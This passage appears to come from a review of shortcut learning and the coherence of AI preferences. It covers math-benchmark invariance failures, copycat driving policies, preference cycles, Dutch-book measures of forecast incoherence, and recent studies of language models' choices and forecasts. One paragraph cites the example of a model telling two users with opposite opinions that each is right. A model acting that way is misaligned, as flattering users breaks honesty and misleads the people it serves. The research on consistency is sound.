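Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, looked for invariance failures in word problems. They took 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and wrote 50 versions of each with new names and numbers but the same steps. They also made harder versions with extra clauses, and versions with a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one of these, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but Llama3-8B and o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

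The table gives results for five of the 25 models. The two o1 models are early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra relevant clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
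| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesized that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and can't reason logically. The drops for new names and numbers are weak support for this. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the open models with a statistical method that allows for some questions being harder than others. Only eight showed a significant change. The new versions contained larger numbers on average, and controlling for this removed the significant effect in four of the eight. For five of the eight, the effect was not significant when the worked examples in the prompt were presented in any of four other formats.

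A model's average score can stay the same despite invariance failures, because the model might gain on some questions what it loses on others. The spread of scores gives a rough idea of how often this happens. Gemma2-9b-it's scores had a standard deviation of 2.99 points across the 50 sets, each of which contained one version of every question. The standard deviation would have been zero if the model had solved the same questions in every set. If the versions in a set are independent, two versions of the same question get different marks about 18% of the time (2 × 2.99² / 100). The same calculation gives about 7% for GPT-4o and o1-preview. Some of these differences probably occur because some versions have harder numbers, and o1-preview's answers also varied when it received the same prompt again.

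The irrelevant clauses are better evidence of invariance failures because they reduce accuracy much more. Długosz and colleagues didn't retest them. Some of the questions are arguably ambiguous, though the kiwi problem is not. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins", and a reader could reasonably think the donation is supposed to matter.

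Showing models eight solved versions of the same question without the irrelevant clause didn't generally fix the failure, although it helped some of the weaker models considerably. Finetuning on a related task didn't generalize reliably either. When Mirzadeh and colleagues finetuned Phi-3.5 on problems with one extra relevant clause, it improved slightly on those but got worse on problems with two.

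### Failures that have disappeared

Two of these weaknesses had largely disappeared from the strongest models by late 2024. New names and numbers made almost no difference to GPT-4o's average accuracy, and two extra clauses didn't lower o1-preview's. BERT's failures on HANS also disappeared when its training included examples of every template. Irrelevant clauses caused fewer errors than before, but o1-preview still failed more than a fifth of the problems that contained them.

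That figure may not apply to the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026, because neither study tested them. Długosz and colleagues published their re-evaluation in 2026 but used open models from the original list. It is also unclear why the o1 models did better than the open ones. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest better training data and better training after the initial stage, either of which could have penalized similar errors directly.

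## What would a shortcut be in a preference or a decision?

Networks that choose actions also learn shortcuts, and some well-documented examples come from imitation learning, where a network learns to drive a car or move a robot from recordings of an expert. Each training example pairs what the expert could observe with what the expert did, and the loss is low when the network predicts the expert's action. The trained network is a policy, a rule that picks an action for each observation.

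### A driver that repeats its last action

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. If the camera records the light, a network trained to imitate the driver can predict braking from it almost perfectly. But when the network drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, so a network that brakes only when the light is on won't stop for a pedestrian.

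To test for this problem, de Haan and colleagues trained pairs of networks with the same design on demonstrations of several Atari games, a hopping robot and a simple control problem. One network in each pair also received the expert's previous action. All the networks predicted held-out expert actions with almost no error, but those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the network with the extra information predicted the expert better but played worse.

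Recent camera frames can reveal the previous action even without a dashboard light. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, describe a car that waits at a red light and drives off when it turns green. A policy that repeats its last action is wrong only at the step when the expert starts to drive. In a recording of 200 decisions, it is 99.5% accurate, but in use the car would never leave the light. Training penalizes this one mistake, but the penalty is small, as it was for the few waterbirds on land.

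Wen and colleagues tried to predict each action of six simulated robots from the nine before it. The actions of networks trained to imitate experts were easier to predict than the experts' own, with an error about eight times lower on the hopping robot. The more predictable a network was relative to its expert, the worse it tended to perform.

A later paper, Wen, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, explicitly classes copying as a shortcut, alongside the cow classifier's use of grass. It compares networks on 100 routes through dense simulated traffic:

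| Network's input | Routes completed | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|
| Seven recent frames | 34.1% | 36.1 |
| Latest frame only | 13.1% | 11.1 |
| Seven frames, plus a rough answer based on the latest one | 49.3% | 12.0 |

The first network often stopped at a traffic light and stayed there until time ran out. Removing the older frames prevented most timeouts, but the network could no longer estimate its own speed and crashed more often. The older frames are therefore useful evidence about how to drive, much as texture is about dog breeds. The third network did best because the rough answer made it rely more on the latest frame while still giving it access to the others.

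It isn't clear how much copying affects current methods. Many newer robots use diffusion policies, which start from random noise and refine it into a sequence of actions. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that older regression policies depended too much on past actions, while diffusion policies depended on them too little. In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that long histories often do no harm if the network is suitably designed and has enough data. They add that nobody has yet rigorously tested how well the causal explanation applies to diffusion policies.

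Other spurious patterns in a history can still mislead these policies. Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, trained a robot to enter a seven-digit code, which requires counting the buttons it has pressed. When they also trained the network directly to report that count, it became more accurate on new expert recordings but less accurate on the robot's own attempts, and the success rate fell from 56% to 19%. The extra training penalized counting errors only on the expert recordings. The researchers blame this limited coverage, because the robot's mistakes produce histories that the recordings don't contain.

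*Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (Zhou, Shi and Li, 2025) introduces a test for driving planners that combines the same second of past motion with several destinations. A planner that only extrapolates from its past motion can't be right for all of them.

In a similar case from reward-based training, an agent learned a video game in which the coin was usually in the same place. The agent then went to that place even when the coin was elsewhere. Learned preferences can go wrong in the same way. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a study of three robot tasks in which a network learned a reward function from people's choices between pairs of behaviors. Even with many comparisons, the network misidentified what the choices depended on.

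### Wrong rules and incoherent rules

None of these policies has to be incoherent, because a system can follow a wrong rule with perfect consistency.

Suppose human raters usually preferred the longer of two responses because it contained more detail. A network trained on their choices might learn to pick the longest option. It would then choose badly when the longer response is padded, but its preferences would still be transitive, because if A is longer than B and B is longer than C, A is longer than C. With a fixed tie-break for responses of equal length, no money pump would work against it, and its choices would be rational for an agent that wants length. *Revealed Rationality* makes the general point that a system can satisfy every axiom of rational choice and still have a terrible objective.

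A network that picks whichever option comes first has an invariance failure instead. Whether its choices also form a cycle depends on the order of the options in each question:

| Options in each question | Choices | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (A, B), (B, C), (A, C) | A, B, A | Consistent with the ranking A, B, C |
| (A, B), (B, C), (C, A) | A, B, C | A cycle |

A shortcut can also produce a cycle without depending on the order of the options. In the academic contracts from the money-pump example, each step down in rank adds $500 in salary. A rule that picks the higher rank unless the salaries differ by at least $1,000, and then picks the higher salary, selects A over B, B over C, and C over A. Training only on choices between neighboring ranks can't distinguish this rule from the coherent one that always picks the higher rank.

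A system that gives each option a fixed score and picks the higher one can't have a preference cycle, whatever the score measures. Cycles become possible when the rule depends on which two options are being compared, as the salary rule does, or on how the options are presented.

Shortcuts in perception are therefore not enough to predict incoherent preferences. A shortcut in judging single options produces mistaken but coherent preferences. Predicting incoherence requires a reason to expect shortcuts in how the system compares options, or different shortcuts in different situations.

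### Single answers and sets of answers

Unlike the misclassification of an image, incoherence such as a cycle of preferences involves several answers, but a training loss usually scores answers one at a time.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, make this mismatch their central argument. Neither ordinary finetuning nor reward-based training includes a term that compares two responses. If a model tells two users with opposite opinions that each is right, both replies may look reasonable until someone compares them. Pres and colleagues propose adding a function of the form

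φ(question 1, answer 1, question 2, answer 2)

which could be 0 when the answers are consistent and −1 when they aren't. They would keep the ordinary loss as well, to prevent trivial solutions. A model that always gave the same answer, for instance, would be consistent in this sense whenever the two questions should have the same answer.

They also acknowledge that consistency may emerge from scoring answers one at a time if the data are regular enough, the model is flexible enough and the training examples cover enough cases.

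### How accuracy reduces cycles

Suppose that three options have a true ranking, A above B above C, and that an agent gets each pair wrong with probability e, independently of the others. There are eight possible sets of answers, and two of them are cycles:

| Choices | Wrong answers | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A over B, B over C, C over A | A against C | (1 − e)² · e |
| B over A, C over B, A over C | A against B, B against C | e² · (1 − e) |

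Adding the two probabilities gives

P(cycle) = e(1 − e) · [(1 − e) + e] = e(1 − e)

An agent that guesses (error rate e = 0.5) has a cycle in 25% of triples, compared with 9% at an error rate of 10% and about 1% at an error rate of 1%. The loss has no term for cycles, but every cycle contains a wrong answer, which the loss does penalize. Training that penalizes only wrong answers can therefore remove most cycles without comparing any two answers. This is a serious problem for the argument that incoherence persists when training doesn't penalize it.

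The calculation may even overestimate the number of cycles, because agents probably confuse neighboring options more often than distant ones. If the error rate is 10% for A against B and for B against C, but only 1% for A against C, 1.8% of triples are cyclic.

Correlated errors can make cycles either more or less common than independent errors do. Suppose that an agent reverses the entire ranking in 10% of triples and gets the rest right. Its error rate is 10% on every pair, but it produces no cycles, as happens with a shortcut that scores each option separately. Now suppose that it gets only A against C wrong in 10% of triples, and only the other two pairs wrong in another 10%. The error rate on each pair is still 10%, but 20% of triples are cyclic. This is the worst case, since the probability of a cycle can't exceed 2e when the error rate on each pair is e. Cycles must therefore disappear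 as e approaches zero, but a modest gain in accuracy doesn't guarantee fewer of them. If an agent went from independent errors at a rate of 10% to the worst pattern at 5%, its share of cyclic triples would rise from 9% to 10%.

The repair also requires accuracy on all three pairs. If training reduces the error rate to 1% on each of the pairs A–B and B–C, but the agent still guesses between A and C, 49% of triples are cyclic. Whether training on the first two pairs improves the third depends on how corrections spread, as with any unpenalized error. For preferences, the persistence argument is strongest for choices that are outside the training distribution or have no right answer.

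### Measuring incoherence as guaranteed profit

Probabilities allow a more precise version of this reasoning. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure a forecaster's incoherence by the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee at the forecaster's stated probabilities. They use the measure to compare language models' forecasts of stock returns. For a set of events, they define

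arbitrage profit = max over bets b of { min over outcomes j of [ Σᵢ bᵢ · (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ] }, with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, and bᵢ is the stake on it, which is negative for a bet against the event. Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The inner minimum is the bettor's profit in the worst outcome, and the outer maximum is the largest profit the bettor can guarantee by choosing the bets. The total stake is limited because otherwise a bettor could double the profit by doubling every bet.

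In one of their examples, z is a stock's return on the next trading day, divided by the standard deviation of its returns over the previous 60. A model gave these probabilities:

| Event | Stated probability | Bettor's position |
|---|---|---|
| z is at least −1 and below 0 | 0.4000 | Buys a third of a ticket |
| z is at least 0 and below 1 | 0.3833 | Buys a third of a ticket |
| z is at least −1 and below 1 | 0.8167 | Sells a third of a ticket |

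The third event happens exactly when one of the first two does, so its probability should be 0.4000 + 0.3833 = 0.7833. A full ticket pays $1 if its event happens. The bettor buys a third of a ticket on each of the first two events for about 26.11 cents in total, and sells a third of a ticket on the third event for 27.22 cents. If z falls between −1 and 1, the bettor collects a third of a dollar on one ticket and pays it out on another. Otherwise no ticket pays. The bettor keeps 1.113 cents either way, a profit of 0.01113 per dollar staked.

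The same number also measures how far the forecasts are from being coherent. Andrews and Sarkar prove that

arbitrage profit = min over coherent forecasts q of { max over events i of |qᵢ − pᵢ| }

This is called the dual form, and it finds the coherent forecast whose largest difference from the stated one is as small as possible. In the example, raising the first two probabilities by 0.01113 and lowering the third by the same amount gives 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056, which add up correctly apart from rounding. The three changes together must close a gap of 0.0334, so at least one of them has to be 0.01113 or more.

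The true probabilities of the events are themselves a coherent forecast. By the dual form, then, if every stated probability is within d of the truth, the arbitrage profit is at most d. This also follows without the dual form, because at the true probabilities a bettor gains at most d on average for each dollar staked, and a guaranteed profit can't be larger than the average one. For example, a forecaster who is always within two percentage points of the truth can lose at most two cents per dollar staked to a Dutch book.

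Training on outcomes, one event at a time, therefore limits incoherence just as training on single choices limits cycles. But the bound holds only if every probability is accurate. A low average error isn't enough. Suppose 13 of 14 forecasts are exactly right and one is too high by 0.28, so the average error is only 0.02. If the 14 include the complement of the misjudged event, a bettor can sell bets on both events and guarantee a profit of at least 14 cents per dollar staked.

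Small incoherences may also add little to the training loss. A common loss for forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A stated probability that is off by d raises the expected score by d². If a forecaster overstates the probabilities of both an event and its complement by 0.1, each forecast's expected score is only 0.01 above the minimum. But a bettor who sells the forecaster a bet paying $1 on each, priced at the stated probabilities, is guaranteed a profit of 20 cents.

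Coherence doesn't imply accuracy. As Andrews and Sarkar point out, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is coherent. A measured profit of zero also applies only to the events in the test. Adding events can reveal more conflicts and never lowers the measured profit.

### Where preferences differ from perception

Both calculations assume that there is a right answer. Whether a photograph shows a cow has one, but a choice between two equally good holiday plans may not. Without a right answer, no single choice is an error, so training on accuracy does not push the system to remove a cycle. A developer can still detect the cycle without labels, but may not know which answers should agree. For example, a language model can answer as a cautious investor in one conversation and as a gambler in another, so *Revealed Rationality* suggests testing for consistency within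 a fixed role.

Where labels do exist, they often come from people, whose judgments can conflict. The conflict can appear even if each person is consistent. Suppose that one rater ranks three responses A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A model that learns the majority answer to every question gets a perfect score and has a preference cycle, while any model with a consistent ranking gets at least one answer wrong. In this case training penalizes coherence. (Some training methods first fit a reward model that gives each response a single number. Such a model can't represent the cycle and would rate these three responses equally.)

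Another difference is that people may search for conflicts among preferences in order to exploit them. The cow classifier fails when someone happens to photograph a cow on a beach, but the dean with three contracts chooses the sequence of offers that costs the candidate money. Rare failures matter more in this case because a trader needs to find only one. A hundred options form 161,700 triples, so an agent that made independent errors on 1% of them would have about 1,600 cyclic triples. The error rate would have to fall to about six in a million to bring the expected number below one. *Revealed Rationality* cites Chadwick and colleagues (2025), who observed that incoherent probabilities and cyclic preferences in language models are directly exploitable. If such a trader takes part in training, though, the agent's losses are penalized like any other errors.

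Reasoning at the time of use works in the opposite direction. An ordinary image classifier produces its answer in a single pass, but a language model can write out a comparison, find a conflict and revise its choice before answering. *Revealed Rationality* (Tak and colleagues, 2026) found that models using more reasoning followed the axioms of expected utility, a standard theory of rational choice under risk, much more closely. Robots can run a similar check. Torne and colleagues had their policy generate several candidate plans, each with a reconstruction of the robot's past actions, and select the plan whose reconstruction best matched what the robot had done.

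Such checks can remove conflicts that training left in place, but only if the system can see or reconstruct the conflicting answers. In their main test, Andrews and Sarkar asked the model for each probability in a separate session, as if the questions came from different users. The model could reason about related events in each session, but it couldn't see its other forecasts.

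## Do language models' choices and forecasts change with details that should not matter?

Accurate choices rarely form cycles, but many of a language model's preferences have no right answer, so only measurement can show whether they are consistent. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 collected many choices or forecasts from language models and checked whether they were consistent with each other. The models mostly responded sensibly to the content of the options. However, the studies reached different conclusions about whether larger models are more consistent, and two found that irrelevant details, such as the order of the options, change the answers.

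### Cycles become rarer in more capable models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time and asked which state the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question repeatedly, with the descriptions in both orders, and combined the answers into a probability that the model would prefer one state to the other.

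They then fitted a utility function, which gives each outcome a number that is higher the more the model prefers it. Because a model doesn't always repeat its answers, the fitted utility of an outcome x is a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). This gives

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the probability is 84%. It exceeds 50% only if μ(x) is larger than μ(y), so the fitted function, like any fixed score, can't reproduce a stable cycle. A good fit is therefore evidence that most of a model's clear preferences follow a single ranking.

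The fit was better for larger models, which also had more confident preferences. The probability that three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle fell as models' scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, rose. It was below 1% for the largest models, whereas random guessing would give 25%. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent values emerge as models grow.

Two features of the design limit what it can show about irrelevant details. Combining the two orders hides position effects, because a model that always picked the first option would get a probability of 50% for every pair and seem indifferent. Three outcomes drawn at random from 500 also usually differ a lot, so the test includes few of the close comparisons in which a model is most likely to make inconsistent choices.

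### The same outcome in seven strengths

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested closer comparisons by varying the strength of one feature in some of the same descriptions. Each description became a "ladder" of seven steps, which might run from a poor-quality generator to an excellent one. The original description is the fourth step, with three worse versions below it and three better ones above. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders and GPT-5.5 checked them. One check required GPT-5.5 to put the seven shuffled steps in exactly the intended order. Of 146 ladders, 100 passed all the checks.

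In the main test, each model compared every step with 30 fixed statements from outside the ladder, 20 times per pair, ten in each order. Each ladder and outside statement together give a curve of seven win rates, one for each step. The curve passes if a better step never wins less often than a worse one. Win rates of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90% would pass, but if the fifth were 45% instead of 65%, the whole curve would fail. Each model produced 3,000 curves.

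The experimenters also asked the models to compare the steps of a ladder directly with each other. Across 16 model configurations, the models chose the better step 97.3% of the time on average, but only 59.5% of the curves passed. The table gives the results for the six models that the experimenters ran both with and without reasoning:

| Model | Direct comparisons correct, no reasoning | Curves that pass, no reasoning | Curves that pass, with reasoning |
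|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 98.6% | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 97.7% | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 98.4% | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.0% | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 95.8% | 25.3% | 58.2% |

Some failures on this test are preference cycles. For example, a model might prefer step 5 to step 4 when it compares them directly, but choose step 4 over an outside statement and the outside statement over step 5. But a curve also fails if the win rate drops from 90% to 80%, even though the model still prefers both steps to the outside statement. The score doesn't distinguish between these cases.

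The result also conflicts less with the low cycle rates in *Utility Engineering* than it may seem to. Each curve contains 21 possible cycles, each made up of two steps and the outside statement. If each cycle had an independent 1% chance of occurring, 19% of curves would contain at least one.

### Noise or incoherence?

Ajayi and colleagues describe their measure as deliberately strict. A curve fails if even one of its six steps is a reversal. If reversals occurred independently, an average pass rate of 59.5% would correspond to a reversal in about one step in twelve.

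Chance could produce some of these reversals. If a model's true probability of choosing the ladder statement rose from 50% to 60% between two steps, the win rate observed in 20 independent trials at each step would still fall about 21% of the time. The experimenters reduced this problem by setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, to zero. Repeated answers should then mostly agree, but the paper doesn't report how often they did. It also defines two checks that could separate noise from real reversals, but gives no results for either. One resamples the answers, and the other counts only drops too large to be chance.

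Ajayi and colleagues argue that noise doesn't explain the failures, because they cluster by topic and noise would affect all topics equally. Among models without reasoning, an average of 38% of curves passed for personal freedom and 40% for religion, compared with 68% for life and species. With reasoning, the figures were 39%, 43% and 89%. But noise could affect topics unequally, because chance reversals are most common where a model is nearly indifferent, and contested topics may include more such comparisons. The figures also rest on only one ladder for religion, three for personal freedom and four for life and species.

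Their data contain better evidence that the failures aren't all artifacts. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 got every direct comparison right, in both orders, on 70 of the 100 ladders, yet 58.7% of its curves failed. The other 30 ladders can account for at most 30 percentage points of that, so at least 28.7% of all its curves failed on ladders it had ordered perfectly. Confusion about which step is better can't explain those failures, although chance could explain some.

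The measure can also be too lenient. A model that chooses the outside statement at every step produces a flat curve, which passes. For Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, 80.1% of curves passed but only 58.0% showed a statistically significant rise, so at least 22% passed without one. A flat curve can be coherent, since even an excellent generator may be worth less than world peace, but it is little evidence of consistency. A model with more extreme preferences can therefore score higher without being more consistent.

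GLM-4.5 Base had the lowest score, 10.1%, but this score is hard to compare with the others. The model had only learned to predict text, and the experimenters calculated its preferences from the probabilities it gave to each answer. Such probabilities rarely tie exactly, so even a tiny dip may have made a curve fail. The explanation in the paper's appendix is a trend in the wrong direction, but 87.4% of this model's curves rose significantly, so small dips are the more likely cause. Without this model, the average pass rate is 62.8%.

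### Portfolios in a different order

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) required twelve models to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. For the seven open models, they avoided sampling noise by reading the scores the network gave to the answers "A" and "B". For the five proprietary models, they sampled answers repeatedly or used the probabilities the provider reported.

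Each question offered investment portfolios described by an expected return of 2% to 18% and a standard deviation of 10% to 55%. The experimenters asked every two-option question in both orders, which lets them separate the effect of a portfolio's content from the effect of its position. Let g be the log-odds of choosing A over B, meaning the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, and let g' be the log-odds after the two portfolios trade places. Then

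content effect = (g − g') / 2

position effect = (g + g') / 2

For example, if g is 3 and g' is −1, the content effect is 2 and the position effect is 1. The model favors the first portfolio for its content, and it also favors whichever portfolio is listed first.

After this correction, the models' choices looked almost perfectly rational. All twelve always favored a portfolio with higher return and lower risk over one worse on both. When a model's choices in two comparisons implied a ranking of three portfolios, its choice in the third comparison matched that ranking at least 95.7% of the time for eleven models and 85.7% of the time for Claude 4.5 Haiku.

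Position had large effects when content gave little guidance. If both options are the same portfolio, a model should give each letter a probability of 50%. Buchanan and Foster score this from 0 to 1, and nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1. A score of 0.001, which Qwen 3 (14B) received, means that one letter gets about 99.95% of the probability. Choosing the first of two identical portfolios costs nothing, but position also affected some choices between different ones. The table shows how often the seven open models chose the same position in both orders, and therefore a different portfolio each time:

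| Type of choice | Decided by position |
|---|---|
| One portfolio is better in both return and risk | 0% |
| One has a higher return, the other a lower risk | 14% |
| The model's estimated preferences value both equally | 42% |

### A third option that nobody should choose

Adding a portfolio that is worse than both of the others should not change the odds between those two. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives. If D is the change in the log-odds, Buchanan and Foster's index is

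index = 2 / (1 + e^|D|)

An index of 1 means that the odds didn't change. The twelve models scored between 0.12 and 0.92.

The index is not a fair ranking of models, though, because it depends on how strongly a model reacts to any difference between portfolios. An extra percentage point of return raises Gemma 4's log-odds by about 1.48 and those of Llama 3.1 (8B) by only 0.039. Dividing D by this number converts the disturbance into percentage points of return. Working back from the average indices gives rough values:

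| Model | Index | Log-odds per percentage point of return | Disturbance in percentage points of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.92 | 0.039 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.76 | 0.162 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.64 | 0.311 | 2.4 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.32 | 0.632 | 2.6 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.12 | 1.482 | 1.8 |

The model with the best index has the largest disturbance here, and the model with the worst index has the smallest. None is trivial, since the returns on offer ranged only from 2% to 18%.

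### Wording and risk

Buchanan and Foster also estimated each model's attitude to risk by fitting the utility function

V = μ − β · (σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percent. A positive β means that the model dislikes risk, and β was positive for all twelve models.

For some models, the estimate depended heavily on wording. For Llama 3.1 (8B), β was 0.0091 with the main prompt but 0.0002 when the same information appeared in a compact, table-like format. If β is above 0.0057, a model with this utility function prefers a portfolio with a 5% return and a 10% standard deviation to one with a 10% return and a 30% standard deviation. The two estimates therefore imply opposite choices, which is a larger failure than a change in the strength of a preference. Gemma 4 was much steadier, with estimates between 0.0044 and 0.0050 across three prompts.

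### Training in a chosen attitude to risk

Buchanan and Foster then finetuned Llama 3.1 (8B) towards two target values of β, 0.0001 and 0.0045. On new portfolios, the estimated values of β were 0.000087 and 0.00456. The score for identical options rose from 0.84 to 0.99 in both cases. The index for irrelevant alternatives rose from 0.92 to 0.95 with the first target but fell to 0.80 with the second.

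The training loss also penalized position effects and disturbances from a third option, so these changes weren't simply a by-product of learning an attitude to risk. An earlier version of the training lacked those penalties, so it better shows the effect of the risk target alone. Its scores for identical options were 0.61 with the first target and 0.997 with the second, and its indices for irrelevant alternatives were only 0.36 and 0.59.

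By that index, finetuning on a risk attitude alone made the model much more sensitive to the third option. But finetuning also made the model react far more strongly to returns. Measured in percentage points of return, the third option's effect fell from about 4.2 before finetuning to 2.1 and 1.3 without the extra penalties, and to 0.1 and 0.6 with them. The two versions of the training also differed in other settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalties. The results do show that finetuning can change the model's sensitivity to position and to a third option.

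### Forecasts and irrelevant remarks

Andrews and Sarkar compared 15 models by arbitrage profit, the amount a bettor could guarantee by betting at a model's stated probabilities. They gave each model a stock's returns over the previous 60 trading days and asked for the probabilities of 14 related events on the next day, such as a return within a certain range. They repeated this for 100 combinations of stock and date.

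The average guaranteed profit per dollar staked varied about a hundredfold, from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' Brier scores, which measure forecast error, ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The two rankings were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Andrews and Sarkar cite a 2025 study by Paleka and colleagues that also found that more coherent models were more accurate.

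The two ranges differ partly because of how the scores work. Much of the Brier score reflects the unpredictability of stock prices, which is the same for every model. The Brier score also squares errors, so some mistakes that give a bettor a large guaranteed profit barely change it.

Even the forecasts of GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent of the 15 models, allowed a guaranteed profit of at least 0.1 cents per dollar on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 1 cent on six. Rounding could account for only 0.005 cents. The model's incoherence increased when the questions had more logical connections. In one experiment, Andrews and Sarkar compared sets of eight forecasts about two stocks. Some sets included all four joint events that make up one of the single-stock events, while the others included joint events that didn't add up to any single-stock event. The sets with all four allowed about 0.1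 cents more profit per dollar. A similar experiment with two days instead of two stocks found a difference of about 0.2 cents.

The experimenters then added one of seven remarks from the person requesting the forecast. Most of them made GPT-OSS-120B significantly less coherent, including "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and one about a phone battery at 70%. The largest effects, up to about tenfold, came from an optimistic remark and from one in which the person admitted knowing little about forecasting but guessed 70%.

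For example, suppose a model would otherwise give an event a probability of 30% and its complement 70%, and the remark pulls each answer a tenth of the way towards 70%. The probabilities become 34% and 70%, which add up to 104%. A bettor who sells half a ticket on each collects 52 cents and pays out 50 whatever happens, a profit of 2 cents per dollar staked, or ten times the model's usual average. The pull on any single answer is small and might look like a reasonable response to someone's opinion.

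Some of the details that made the forecasts less coherent were relevant. Naming the company reduced coherence slightly, and adding a news headline reduced it much more. Supplying the frequency of each range of returns over the 60 days improved coherence, but telling the model to count those frequencies itself reduced it considerably. Andrews and Sarkar tried these variations only on GPT-OSS-120B. A tenfold increase in that model's incoherence brings it to about 2 cents per dollar, still only a tenth of Mistral Small 3.2's ordinary level.

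### Scale and reasoning

*Utility Engineering* found that preferences become more coherent with scale, but *Incoherent Values?* did not. Without reasoning, the share of GPT-5.4 curves that passed rose from 25.3% for Nano to 54.1% for Mini, then fell to 41.3% for the standard model, though three sizes of one model are too few to establish a trend. Two much smaller open models, Ministral-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, reached 58.2% and 60.0%. Ajayi and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that small models may become more coherent through distillation, which trains them on the outputs of a larger model.

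The two studies may disagree because they measured different things. Mazeika and colleagues looked for cycles among widely different outcomes, and a model can avoid those cycles if it learns a rough ranking. Ajayi and colleagues tested whether models respond consistently to small differences. In the portfolio experiment, the larger model in each of two families had slightly fewer cycles. But the share of trade-offs decided by position hardly changed from the smaller Llama model (14.4%) to the larger (15.0%), and fell only from 20.0% to 16.1% between the Qwen models. Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, had the lowest share, at 4.4%, so scale may help in some cases.

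Newer models weren't always more coherent forecasters either. GPT-OSS-120B, released in August 2025, was more coherent on the stock questions than Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in 2026.

The evidence on reasoning is also mixed. The claim that reasoning matters more than scale is based on the three GPT-5.4 models, for which reasoning raised the share of passing curves by 17 to 33 percentage points. The other three models changed by +4.1, +2.1 and −8.8 points. When Buchanan and Foster asked four small open models to explain their reasoning before choosing a portfolio, the position effect grew in all four and reversed direction in one. For Llama 3.1 (8B), it grew from the equivalent of about 4.5 percentage points of return to about 14. In *Revealed Rationality*, by contrast, more reasoning went with fewer violations. Asking a small model to explain itself may not have the same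 effect as training a model to reason, but reasoning evidently doesn't guarantee consistency.

### How far this resembles shortcut learning

In both the portfolio and image experiments, a network could represent the relevant feature and still let an irrelevant one affect its answer. The irrelevant feature had much less influence on the portfolio choices, however. A conflicting background often led the Waterbirds classifier to misidentify a bird that it could recognize on plain gray. In the open models' 1,260 comparisons with a clearly better portfolio, position never changed the choice. Position mattered when the portfolios were close in value, so it acted more like a tie-breaker than a substitute for judging them.

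A shortcut works because it scores well on the training distribution. None of the three 2026 studies examined whether, in the models' training data, the first option was more often the right answer or numbers mentioned in passing tended to be good forecasts. The position effects and the responses to irrelevant remarks are therefore invariance failures that might come from shortcuts, but the studies do not establish that they do.

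### Noise, imitation and forced choice

Random variation between answers can't explain most of the effects in the portfolio and forecasting experiments. The scores that Buchanan and Foster read from open models are the same every time for a given prompt. In Andrews and Sarkar's main experiment, 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical in all five repetitions, and averaging the repetitions reduced incoherence only modestly. Random variation could still explain an unknown share of the failed curves in *Incoherent Values?*.

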